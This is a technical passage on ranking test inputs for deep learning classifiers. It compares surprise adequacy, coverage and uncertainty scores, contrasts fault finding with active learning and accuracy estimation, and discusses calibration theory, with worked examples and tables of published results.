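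$$\hat f_c(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f_c(x)$$

$K_H$ is the bump, and $H$ sets its width. The method separates the classes because an input may look ordinary compared with the training data as a whole but unusual for its predicted class.

LSA is slow because it compares each input with every training example in the class. It can also fail numerically when there are many neurons, so in practice it uses one layer and leaves out neurons whose activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis-distance based surprise adequacy (MDSA) is cheaper, as it needs only the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training traces:

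$$\text{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\alpha(x)-\mu)}$$

MDSA is the distance of an input's trace from the mean trace, adjusted for how much the traces vary in each direction. If the traces are Gaussian, the negative log density equals $\tfrac12\text{MDSA}^2$ plus a constant, so MDSA ranks inputs by how low the density of their traces is.

Real traces usually form several clusters, so a single mean can be misleading. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron, the two training examples of class A have activations 0 and 2, and the only example of class B has activation 10. The overall mean is 4, so an input with activation 4 has an MDSA of zero, the lowest possible, although no training example is near it. Class A alone has a mean and standard deviation of 1, which gives the same input a score of 3. Weiss and Tonella describe variants that avoid this problem by fitting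 a separate estimate to each predicted class or to each cluster of traces.

Novelty detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, uses the same kinds of estimate. LSA extends earlier work that used kernel density estimates to detect adversarial examples. Novelty differs from uncertainty because it doesn't require a competing class. If a classifier on the same neuron had its boundary at 6 and its confidence grew with distance from it, it would be more confident in class A at −20 than at 4. An uncertainty score would therefore rank the input at 4 first, while LSA would rank the input at −20 first because it is far from the training activations.

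### Distance-based surprise

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) does involve a second class. It takes three steps:

1. Find $x_a$, the training example closest to the input $x$ among those with the same predicted class.
2. Find $x_b$, the training example closest to $x_a$ among those with any other predicted class.
3. Divide the first distance by the second.

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}$$

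Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue that the DSA ratio indicates how close an input is to the class boundary, which would make it similar to the margin score. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input to the class of the closest training example, has a similar ratio as its margin. This ratio divides the distance from $x$ to the nearest example of the predicted class by the distance from $x$ to the nearest example of any other class. It is 1 at a tie and smaller elsewhere. DSA differs only in measuring the second distance from $x_a$ instead of $x$.

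In the one-neuron layer, class A again has training activations at 0 and 2, and class B has one at 10. LSA uses bumps with a standard deviation of 1.

| Activation of the input | Predicted class | DSA | Nearest-neighbour ratio | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3.6 |
| 5.9 | A | 3.9/8 = 0.49 | 3.9/4.1 = 0.95 | 9.2 |
| −20 | A | 20/10 = 2 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 201.6 |
| 9.9 | B | 0.1/8 = 0.0125 | 0.1/7.9 = 0.013 | 0.9 |

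The input at 5.9 is almost exactly halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. The nearest-neighbour ratio ranks it first, as a margin score should. DSA gives it only 0.49 and ranks the input at −20 far ahead of it, because DSA is 0.5 halfway between the classes but has no upper limit on the far side of class A. An input at −5 scores as high as one at the midpoint.

DSA therefore responds to both ambiguity and atypicality. An input is ambiguous when another class competes with the predicted class. As an input moves from 2 towards 6, DSA rises from 0 to 0.5 and ranks inputs in the same order as the nearest-neighbour ratio. An input is atypical when it has weak support among the training examples of the predicted class, which is why DSA is high at −20 even though B is not a serious competitor there.

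LSA measures only how atypical an input is. Inputs at 4 and −2 are equally far from the examples of class A, so both have an LSA score of 3.6. Their DSA scores are 0.25 and 0.20, slightly higher for the input at 4, which is on the side of class B.

Every ranking in the table puts the input at 9.9 last because its activation is very close to that of a training example of B. If its true class is A, the input is a fault, and detecting it would require information that this layer doesn't contain.

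### Early experiments with surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprising inputs are harder to classify, using the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which their networks were 99.31% and 82.27% accurate. They sorted the images by LSA or DSA and measured accuracy on progressively larger groups, starting either from the least surprising image or from the most surprising. Accuracy was lower on groups with more surprising images. This is good evidence that surprise is related to natural errors, but they compared these groups with randomly chosen ones, not with groups chosen by softmax probabilities.

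Byun and colleagues made that comparison in 2019, ranking inputs by confidence, uncertainty and surprise. They measured confidence as the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and surprise as DSA computed from the last layer or the last two. For uncertainty they used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Training often includes dropout, but they also left it on during testing, ran each input 10 or 100 times and measured how uncertain the combined predictions were.

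Byun and colleagues tested four digit classifiers on a newer collection of digits, where accuracy ranged from 72.90% to 95.74%. They also tested two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway's centre line, using images from a flight simulator. Those networks output numbers instead of classes, so any error above a fixed limit counted as a fault.

The paper reports APFD scores from 74.9% to 94.8%, but its version of APFD is equivalent to RAUC. The range also covers different tasks. The lowest score came from dropout on one of the taxiing networks, where Byun and colleagues did not run DSA. On the digits, the scores were close together:

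| Digit model | Accuracy | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 runs | DSA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 |

A random order would score about 51 on model A and 58 on model D, so all three rankings were much better than chance. DSA and softmax entropy never differed by more than 0.6 points. This may be because activations so close to the output contain much the same information as the probabilities. Using the last two layers lowered DSA's score on three of the four models, all except C. Byun and colleagues could not test deeper inside the network, because DSA took too much time and memory there.

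Feng and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage instead of sorting them by surprise, so their score of only 0.658 on MNIST, far below DeepGini, need not conflict with these results. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and counts how many a set of inputs fills. The additional method tries to fill every bucket, including those for unsurprising inputs. With 1,000 buckets, the DSA version had filled all it could after 531 images. Each image fills at most one bucket, so the remaining images were practically tied. The low score is evidence against ordering tests by surprise coverage, but not against ranking them by surprise.

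### Which scores belong to active learning

Uncertainty sampling ranks inputs by the model's predictions, so two inputs with identical predicted probabilities must tie. None of the coverage or surprise scores meets this condition, because inputs with the same probabilities can have different hidden activations. Several of them do resemble other kinds of active learning:

| Ranking | What moves an input forward | Closest match in active learning |
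|---|---|---|
| Dropout entropy | Uncertain predictions, averaged over many runs | Uncertainty sampling |
| DSA | Distance from the predicted class, relative to the gap between classes | Margin sampling between classes, novelty elsewhere |
| LSA and MDSA | Low density among the training traces | Search for novel inputs |
| NBC and SNAC, total method | Number of neurons outside their training range | A crude search for novel inputs |
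| Any coverage measure, additional method | Neurons or sections not yet covered | Diversity sampling, such as core-set selection |
| NAC, total method | Number of strongly active neurons | None |
| KMNC and TKNC, total method | Almost nothing, since inputs tie | None |

Weiss and Tonella argue that an active learner should look for inputs that the training data represents poorly, and LSA and MDSA measure this. Density-weighted methods, which Settles describes, instead favour uncertain inputs that resemble many others in the pool, because the label of an isolated outlier may teach the model little about the rest. A tester has less reason to avoid outliers, because a fault on an isolated input still counts.

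Among coverage and surprise scores, theory about uncertainty sampling might partly apply only to DSA. DSA can rank inputs between two classes in the same order as a nearest-neighbour margin. For inputs far from all the training data, it can rank one with no close competing class above one on the boundary, so results about sampling near the boundary don't apply.

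## Finding errors and improving the model are different goals

Test input prioritisation can look like a case of active learning because output-based rankings share their formulas with uncertainty sampling. The argument that it is one has four premises: both procedures choose inputs from an unlabelled pool, both use the model's current state to choose them, both reduce the labelling needed, and both aim to learn.

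### The argument, premise by premise

Testers and active learners can both choose inputs from a pool. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Active Learning* that an active learner can also construct its own queries or decide about inputs one at a time as they arrive. Test prioritisation ranks all the inputs together, so pool-based active learning is the right comparison.

Test prioritisation and active learning both use the model's state to choose which inputs to label. Active learning keeps retraining the model, so early labels can affect later choices, which they cannot do in test prioritisation. Both methods save labels, but the saving is measured in faults found per label for test prioritisation and in accuracy gained per label for active learning.

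The premise about learning fails for pure testing, because the tester learns some of the inputs the model gets wrong but the model's weights stay the same. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, separates the task of ranking inputs by how likely they are to expose wrong predictions from the task of sampling inputs for retraining. Byun and colleagues (2019) also posed separate research questions for finding errors and for retraining.

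The premise holds if people use the labelled inputs for retraining. Guo and colleagues write that such retraining "can be seen as one-stage active learning after training".

Prioritisation therefore becomes active learning when a team adds the labelled inputs to the training data and retrains the model, but not when the team only counts and reports the faults. Retraining completes one round of pool-based active learning, with the ranking as the acquisition function. If the ranking is output-based, that round is uncertainty sampling. A team could also do both, reporting the faults first and retraining on the same labels later.

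Pure testing is closer to active search than to active learning, although "active learning" could be used more broadly for any procedure that chooses which inputs to label. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines active search as finding as many members of a given class as possible. In testing, that class is the inputs the model gets wrong. An active searcher can revise the plan after each label, whereas a ranked list fixes the order in advance.

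For a fixed list, the best order is simple. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ is a fault. If a tester labels a set $S$, the expected number of faults is

$$\sum_{x \in S} r(x)$$

Sorting by $r(x)$ maximises this sum for every budget, even if faults tend to occur together. An active learner instead wants to maximise

$$\text{error}(\text{current model}) - \text{error}(\text{model retrained with } S)$$

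The improvement from training on a set of labelled inputs usually can't be split into a separate contribution from each input, because how much a label helps depends on which other labels the learner already has.

### Where the goals disagree

Suppose a classifier must sort numbers into class A, below 5, and class B, above 5. The training data contain only 4, labelled A, and 10, labelled B. Training puts the boundary halfway between the highest known A and the lowest known B, at 7, so the classifier gets every number between 5 and 7 wrong. The pool contains 6.5, 6.51 and 7.2.

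| Inputs labelled | Faults found | Boundary after retraining | Width of the region still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 7.2 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 6.5 and 6.51 | 2 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

A tester counts the near-duplicates 6.5 and 6.51 as two faults, but the second label does not move the boundary. Labelling 7.2 reveals no fault, because the classifier already gets it right, but training on that label removes 70% of the region that is still misclassified. An uncertainty score would rank 7.2 first because it is closest to the boundary. Not every correctly classified input is useful for training, since a label for 3 would leave the boundary at 7.

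Real faults also come in groups. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted misclassified inputs into clusters with similar features. They retrained a model on 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. For handwritten digits, retraining corrected 67% of the remaining faults in the same cluster but only 21% of those in the others. For film reviews, the figures were 79% and 16%. A tester who labelled fifty inputs from one cluster would find fifty faults, but retraining on them would leave most faults in the other clusters uncorrected.

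Some faults are also better training data than others. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues retrained models on adversarial examples chosen by a score. The score favours examples for which the model also gives the wrong class a high probability on slightly altered copies. Selecting by this score improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random selection and by 40% to 45% more than selection by DeepGini, so DeepGini must have done worse than random selection.

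The two goals also conflict on inputs that are ambiguous even to people. Suppose half of all annotators read a handwritten digit as a 4 and half as a 9. If the model predicts 9, there is a 50% chance that the annotator who labels the input will read it as a 4, making it a fault. That chance is high, so a ranking that aims to find faults should put the input near the front. But retraining can't correct such an error, and one more label would improve the model little.

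Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) note in *Active Testing* that popular active learning methods avoid aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, and look for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

Training several models can help to distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs the models haven't learned. If two models both predict (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the two labels are equally likely. If one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but a label would show which model is right. The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions leaves 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Active learning methods often use this difference, called mutual information, as an acquisition function. DeepGini and the other output-based scores use only one set of probabilities,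 so they can't make this distinction.

### One set of rankings, two uses

Weiss and Tonella tested the same 39 rankings for both finding errors and improving the model. Of these, 24 were based on coverage, ten on surprise and five on uncertainty, including DeepGini. Their four case studies were MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and IMDb film reviews.

For each case study, Weiss and Tonella used a nominal test set of ordinary inputs and a mixed set that combined those inputs with an equal number of corrupted ones. They chose corrupted inputs rather than adversarial ones. The corruptions included noise and blur for images, and typing errors and wrong autocorrections for reviews. Because training is partly random, they repeated the experiments with 100 separately trained models per case study.

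These are the APFD values, in per cent, for eleven of the rankings. "Mixed" means the set with corrupted inputs, and the coverage rankings use the total method.

| Ranking | MNIST | MNIST mixed | Fashion | Fashion mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 mixed | IMDb | IMDb mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22 | 87.80 | 86.35 | 72.36 | 70.89 | 68.90 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| MaxP | 98.22 | 88.09 | 86.42 | 72.26 | 70.81 | 68.79 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
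| Margin | 98.21 | 88.61 | 86.28 | 71.80 | 70.55 | 68.47 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Entropy | 98.20 | 87.27 | 86.03 | 72.47 | 70.97 | 69.03 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Dropout | 97.35 | 90.59 | 83.71 | 73.07 | – | – | 60.38 | 56.56 |
| DSA | 92.48 | 69.73 | 76.71 | 71.48 | 61.17 | 57.93 | 66.20 | 65.18 |
| MDSA, per class | 89.86 | 68.64 | 64.34 | 64.29 | 56.13 | 52.98 | 65.78 | 64.14 |
| LSA, per class | 87.47 | 65.13 | 60.99 | 64.26 | 49.77 | 47.28 | 55.83 | 56.14 |
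| SNAC | 51.30 | 70.36 | 49.71 | 59.63 | 50.31 | 49.88 | 51.32 | 50.01 |
| NAC, threshold 0.75 | 38.64 | 44.97 | 41.25 | 45.35 | 48.58 | 46.52 | 26.53 | 30.82 |
| KMNC, 2 sections | 40.96 | 29.76 | 49.52 | 40.13 | 50.17 | 50.34 | 51.41 | 50.05 |

The four scores computed from a single set of softmax probabilities perform nearly equally well on every test set, and all of them beat every surprise and coverage ranking. Their results are lower on CIFAR-10 partly because the model gets about 31% of the ordinary images wrong, and with that many errors even a perfect order would score only about 84.6% on this measure.

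Several coverage rankings did worse than a random order, which would score about 50%. KMNC's lowest score, 29.76%, was on the mixed MNIST set. A low score is expected with the total method, because it puts inputs last if many of their neurons activate outside the training range.

For the retraining experiment, Weiss and Tonella split each test set into two parts. They ranked one part, added the highest-ranked inputs and their labels to the training data, and retrained the model. They selected 20% of a nominal set or 10% of a mixed set, which is the same number of inputs. They then measured accuracy on the other part, and repeated the procedure with randomly selected inputs.

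The first two rows below give accuracy in per cent. The other rows give the difference from random selection in percentage points. The four nominal sets come first, followed by the four mixed sets.

| | MNIST | Fashion | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | MNIST mixed | Fashion mixed | CIFAR-10 mixed | IMDb mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 99.15 | 90.15 | 69.16 | 83.72 | 93.68 | 72.17 | 64.74 | 80.28 |
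| Random selection | 99.15 | 90.12 | 69.42 | 83.95 | 95.52 | 75.20 | 65.66 | 81.45 |
| DeepGini | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| MaxP | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.90 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
| Margin | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.22 | +1.02 | +1.16 | +0.40 | +0.31 |
| Entropy | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.06 | +0.18 | +0.82 | +1.37 | +0.55 | +0.38 |
| Dropout | +0.05 | +0.15 | – | +0.20 | +1.22 | +1.53 | – | +0.35 |
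| DSA | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| MDSA, per class | +0.03 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.64 | +0.36 | +0.47 |
| LSA, per class | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.78 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| SNAC | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.09 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.58 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| NAC, threshold 0.75 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.12 | −0.26 | −0.86 | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.78 |
| KMNC, 2 sections | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −1.87 | −1.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

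On ordinary MNIST images, DeepGini found faults almost perfectly, with an APFD of 98.22%. Yet retraining on the images it chose improved accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points more than retraining on randomly chosen ones, or seven images in 10,000. The model was already 99.15% accurate, so it had little room to improve. It had more room on the mixed MNIST set, where accuracy rose from 93.68% to 95.52% with randomly chosen images and to 96.41% with DeepGini's. About two thirds of the improvement with DeepGini therefore came from having more labelled images, however they were chosen.

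DSA shows more clearly that the two goals differ. On the mixed MNIST set, its APFD was 18 points below DeepGini's, but its retraining gain was almost the same. Weiss and Tonella compared all 741 pairs of rankings and corrected for the number of comparisons. The output-based scores were significantly better than DSA at finding faults, with large effects, but the differences in retraining were small and not significant.

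The IMDb results indicate how much chance affects the retraining figures. With two classes, the four softmax scores rank the reviews in the same order, so they should select the same ones. Yet their gains on ordinary reviews ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 points, a difference that must come from randomness in training. DSA's gain of 0.24 points is within that range.

Even the worst rankings would look useful without a comparison to random selection. The inputs KMNC selected raised accuracy on the mixed Fashion-MNIST set from 72.17% to 73.24%, but randomly selected inputs raised it to 75.20%.

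Weiss and Tonella say that a prioritiser can serve as an acquisition function, but that the goal is then "slightly shifted" from finding inputs the model gets wrong to finding inputs the training data represent poorly. The results support a difference between the goals but do not fully support this explanation. If selecting poorly represented inputs were enough, LSA and MDSA should be the best choices for retraining, but on the mixed MNIST set they gained only 0.11 and 0.04 points.

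### When errors make good training data

Some active learning methods deliberately look for errors. *REAL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) groups unlabelled texts by their hidden activations, assumes that the most common prediction in each group is correct, and treats texts with a different prediction as likely errors. Groups with more of these likely errors, or with stronger disagreement, receive a larger share of the labels.

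Chen and colleagues tested this method on five text collections, starting from small labelled sets and adding labels over eight rounds. Its average accuracy was 1.57 to 2.55 points above random selection, compared with 0.39 to 2.04 points for selection by entropy. Looking for errors can therefore help improve a model, especially while it still has much to learn. But unlike a plain ranking, the method also spreads its labels over the groups where errors seem common.

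The 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers 15 selection methods and budgets of 50 to 200 labels. In the 22 classification settings, with an average budget of 125 labels, DSA selected an average of 105 faults and DeepGini selected 59. Retraining favoured DeepGini instead, with an average gain of 3.59 points compared with a loss of 0.28 for DSA. KMNC had the highest average gain, at 4.37 points.

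One of their settings, a digit classifier with 98.68% accuracy, shows a problem with the retraining measure:

| Selection method | Faults found, average of 125 labels | Accuracy gain (points) | Largest possible gain (points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| KMNC | 2.25 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| DeepGini | 51.25 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| DSA | 59.75 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the inputs that each method did not select. The model started with 132 faults, and DSA removed about 60 of them from the evaluation set, which left fewer for retraining to correct. The last column adjusts for this by giving each gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible for that method. Random selection still achieved about 72%, compared with 55% for DeepGini and 57% for DSA, so having fewer faults left to correct explains only part of the difference. The random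 images included just one fault, so much of the gain probably came from the additional training itself.

DSA's average loss also depends heavily on two collections of Android apps, on which retraining reduced accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Judging by the figures, Zhang and colleagues retrained these models only on the selected apps, nearly all of which were faults. Training a model only on inputs it misclassified may well make it worse on ordinary inputs. But DSA also did worse than random selection on all four models for ordinary film reviews, by 1.9 to 3.3 points.

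DSA's success at finding faults in this study is hard to reconcile with Weiss and Tonella's results. On one film review model with 87.48% accuracy, 123 of the 125 reviews that DSA selected were faults. In Weiss and Tonella's experiment, DSA ranked film reviews less well than DeepGini. The studies used different models, and Zhang and colleagues looked only at the top of the list. These differences may account for some of the gap, but DSA's hit rate needs replication.

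### Estimating accuracy

Another use of test labels is to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Garnett and colleagues use the term "active surveying" for a similar task, predicting what proportion of the inputs belong to a class.

Labelling only the top of a ranked list gives a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy, and a better ranking makes the estimate worse. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 50 faults, so accuracy is 95%. If the first 100 inputs on the list include 30 of the faults, accuracy on the labelled inputs is only 70%.

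Kossen and colleagues call their solution active testing. It still favours likely faults, but draws inputs at random with known probabilities and then corrects for them. If $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ the number of labels and $q(i_m)$ the probability of drawing input $i_m$ at step $m$, the estimated average loss is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_{i_m}$$

Here $\ell_{i_m}$ is the loss on the input drawn at step $m$, and $v_m$ is its weight. The weight depends on $u_m = q(i_m)\,(N-m+1)$, which is how many times likelier the draw was than under uniform random selection:

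$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-u_m}{u_m}$$

Setting the loss $\ell$ to 1 for a fault and 0 for a correct prediction gives an estimate of the error rate. Inputs with a high chance of selection get a low weight $v_m$. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be selected, every weight is 1. The estimate is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

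With a single label, the weight is $1/(Nq)$. For example, a pool of 100 inputs might contain five faults, each with a 10% chance of selection, while the other 95 inputs share the remaining 50%. Half the time the selected input is a fault, and its weight is $1/(100 \times 0.1) = 0.1$. The estimated error rate is therefore either 0.1 or 0 and averages 0.05, the true rate. Without the weight, the average would be 0.5. Uniform random selection is also unbiased, but its estimate is either 1 or 0 and has 19 times the variance.

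The correction requires every unlabelled input to have some chance of selection. Working down a ranked list gives the next input a probability of 1 and all others 0, so no weights can remove the bias afterwards. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes an alternative that allows a fixed order. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the loss on every input in the pool, and the average of these predictions is the estimate. The estimate's accuracy depends on the surrogate, and it is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

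Ideally, an input's probability of selection would be proportional to its true loss. Nobody knows that loss before labelling, so Kossen and colleagues use the loss predicted by a surrogate model. For accuracy, the predicted loss is one minus the surrogate's probability for the class that the tested model chose. If the tested model acts as its own surrogate, this is the least confidence score, used to set an input's probability of selection rather than its rank.

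*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing inputs in proportion to the root mean square of their predicted loss instead of its average. When estimating accuracy, this is the square root of least confidence. An input with a 25% chance of being a fault is then five times as likely to be drawn as one with a 1% chance, instead of 25 times.

Confident errors are also a problem here because, if the model acts as its own surrogate, they have a very low chance of selection but a very large weight if selected. In a pool of 10,000, with one label and a selection chance of one in a million, the weight is 100. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy underestimated the loss by several orders of magnitude for some images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with only 250 training images, selecting by a standard network's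 own entropy was worse than selecting uniformly at random.

Active testing worked better with surrogates that make different mistakes. With several separately trained networks as the surrogate, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

Acquisition functions that are good for training can be poor for estimation. Digits that people can't agree on still count towards the error rate, so active testing can't ignore them. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, mutual information did worse than entropy because it ignores this kind of ambiguity. A biased estimate of the loss can also help during training by offsetting other biases, but it has no such benefit when the estimate is the goal.

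*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies active testing to language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead divides the inputs into groups. Neyman allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its losses. For three equal groups with fault rates of 1%, 50% and 100%, the standard deviations are about 0.1, 0.5 and 0, so the groups should get about 17%, 83% and 0% of the labels. A tester looking for faults would start with the last group, but if its fault rate is already known, more labels there do not improve the estimate.

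Predictions from another model, which are easier to get than labels, can also change which inputs are best to select. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use these predictions in place of labels to calculate an approximate loss $\tilde\ell_i$ for every input, with average $\tilde R$. They then estimate the average of $\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$, which equals the average true loss for any fixed $\lambda$. The ideal probability of selecting an input is proportional to the absolute value of this expression for that input. With 0–1 loss, $\lambda = 1$ and $\tilde R = 0.05$, a fault that the other model also flags has a value of 0.05, the same as a correctly classified input that the other model does not flag. A fault that the other model misses has a value of 1.05.

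Testers can still find faults and estimate accuracy at the same time. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, which uses confidence, surprise or both to look for likely faults. It draws about 80% of its inputs this way and the rest uniformly at random, then corrects the accuracy estimate for the unequal selection probabilities. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, DeepEST found between 5 and 30 times as many faults as existing sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were similarly precise.

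Zhang and colleagues got a much less favourable result for DeepEST, with an average estimation error of 22.68 points in classification, compared with 1.97 for random selection. But they seem to have left out the weights that correct for biased selection. For one digit classifier with an error rate of about 5%, DeepEST selected an average of 38 faults among 125 images, or 30%. The reported error was 25.57 points, almost exactly the difference between those two rates. Their result shows how large the bias is without the weights, but it is not a fair test of DeepEST.

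## When uncertainty sampling works, according to theory

Theory about finding faults and theory about learning depend on different conditions. Fault-finding theory covers when ranking a fixed model's predictions puts the likely errors first, while learning theory covers how many labels it takes to train an accurate model.

### The best order for finding faults

Sorting inputs by $r(x)$, the probability that input $x$ is a fault, maximises the expected number of faults found for any labelling budget. Sorting by least confidence gives the same order if, for every input, the model's top probability equals the true chance that its prediction is right.

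The proof takes a few lines. Let $S$ be the first $n$ inputs on the sorted list and $T$ any other set of $n$ inputs. Cross out the inputs that $S$ and $T$ share, which leaves the same number, $k$, in each. Every input left in $S$ ranks at least as high as every input left in $T$, so

$$\sum_{x \in S} r(x) - \sum_{x \in T} r(x) \;\ge\; k \min_{x \in S \setminus T} r(x) - k \max_{x \in T \setminus S} r(x) \;\ge\; 0$$

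For example, if four inputs have error chances of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01, labelling the first two finds 0.85 faults on average, while labelling any other pair finds at most 0.55.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a matching result for classifiers that may decline to answer. If a fixed classifier must answer a given share of inputs, its error rate on those answers is lowest when it answers the inputs it is least likely to get wrong. This leaves as many errors as possible among the inputs it declines, so those are the ones a tester would label.

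If every image in a pool has one clearly correct label, a fixed model is either right or wrong about each, so $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1. To meet the condition on the top probability, that probability would have to be 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every fault. But the largest of $C$ probabilities is never below $1/C$, so only a model that made no mistakes could meet the condition. A usable condition therefore has to apply to groups of inputs.

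### Calibration and order

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify about 900 of 1,000 inputs to which it gives a top probability of 0.9. Each input can still have an unambiguous label, because the 10% chance of error describes the group and not any single input.

Let $s(x)$ be any score and $e(s)$ the error rate among inputs with score $s$. If a ranking uses only the score, inputs with the same score are interchangeable, and each adds $e(s)$ faults on average. The proof above then works with $e(s(x))$ in place of $r(x)$, so the best ranking that uses only this score sorts by $e$. Sorting by the score gives the same order as long as the error rate rises with the score. Franc and colleagues build on a similar idea, the "proper uncertainty score", which only has to put inputs in the same order as their true risk.

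Calibration meets this weaker condition, because for least confidence it means $e(s) = s$. But a model can be overconfident everywhere and still meet it:

| Top probability | Inputs | Actual error rate | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 2% | 16 |

If these probabilities were accurate, there would be about five faults, but there are 71. The first 50 labels still find 25 of them, and no ranking based on the top probability alone could find more.

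Conversely, calibrated probabilities can be useless for ranking inputs. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a probability of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated but all its inputs tie. Tied inputs can also differ in error rate. For example, inputs with a least confidence score of 0.1 might consist of two equal groups, with error rates of 1% and 19%. A ranking based on hidden layers that separated the groups would beat the best ranking by output probabilities.

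Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure ranking error separately from calibration. When a classifier answers only a given share of inputs, ranking error is its accuracy on the best possible choice of that many inputs minus its accuracy on the ones it is most confident about. Recalibrating the probabilities with a fixed increasing function preserves their order, so it doesn't change the ranking error.

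The most common form of recalibration, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With two classes, the top probability becomes

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})/T}}$$

With two classes, the top probability rises with the gap between the two raw scores at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how images rank by confidence. With more classes, the ranking can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of two images with outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20). The model is initially more confident about the first image. At $T = 0.3$, the top probabilities become 0.59 and 0.77, so the model is now more confident about the second. The ranking reverses because the first image has a close runner-up and the second does not.

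The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such recalibration rarely alters the ranking. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 classifiers of ImageNet photographs, reports that temperature scaling improved the ranking in most cases. ImageNet's many classes leave more room for reordering. The same study shows that calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. In one family of networks, larger models were worse calibrated but ranked their predictions better, while in another, larger models were better calibrated but ranked them worse.

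The error rate $e(s)$ also depends on the pool. A score that sorts ordinary photographs well may fail on other inputs, including adversarial inputs that cause confident errors.

### Learning a boundary with few labels

Much of the theory about learning starts from the version space, the set of classifiers that agree with every label so far. Each new label removes the classifiers that get it wrong, so a good query is one whose answer will remove many.

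Take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label − below some threshold and + above it. The learner knows that 0 is − and 1 is +, and the true threshold is 0.3. If training always puts the boundary in the middle of the remaining range, querying the input closest to the boundary amounts to a binary search:

| Input queried | Label | Range left for the threshold | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 to 1 | 1 |
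| 0.5 | + | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
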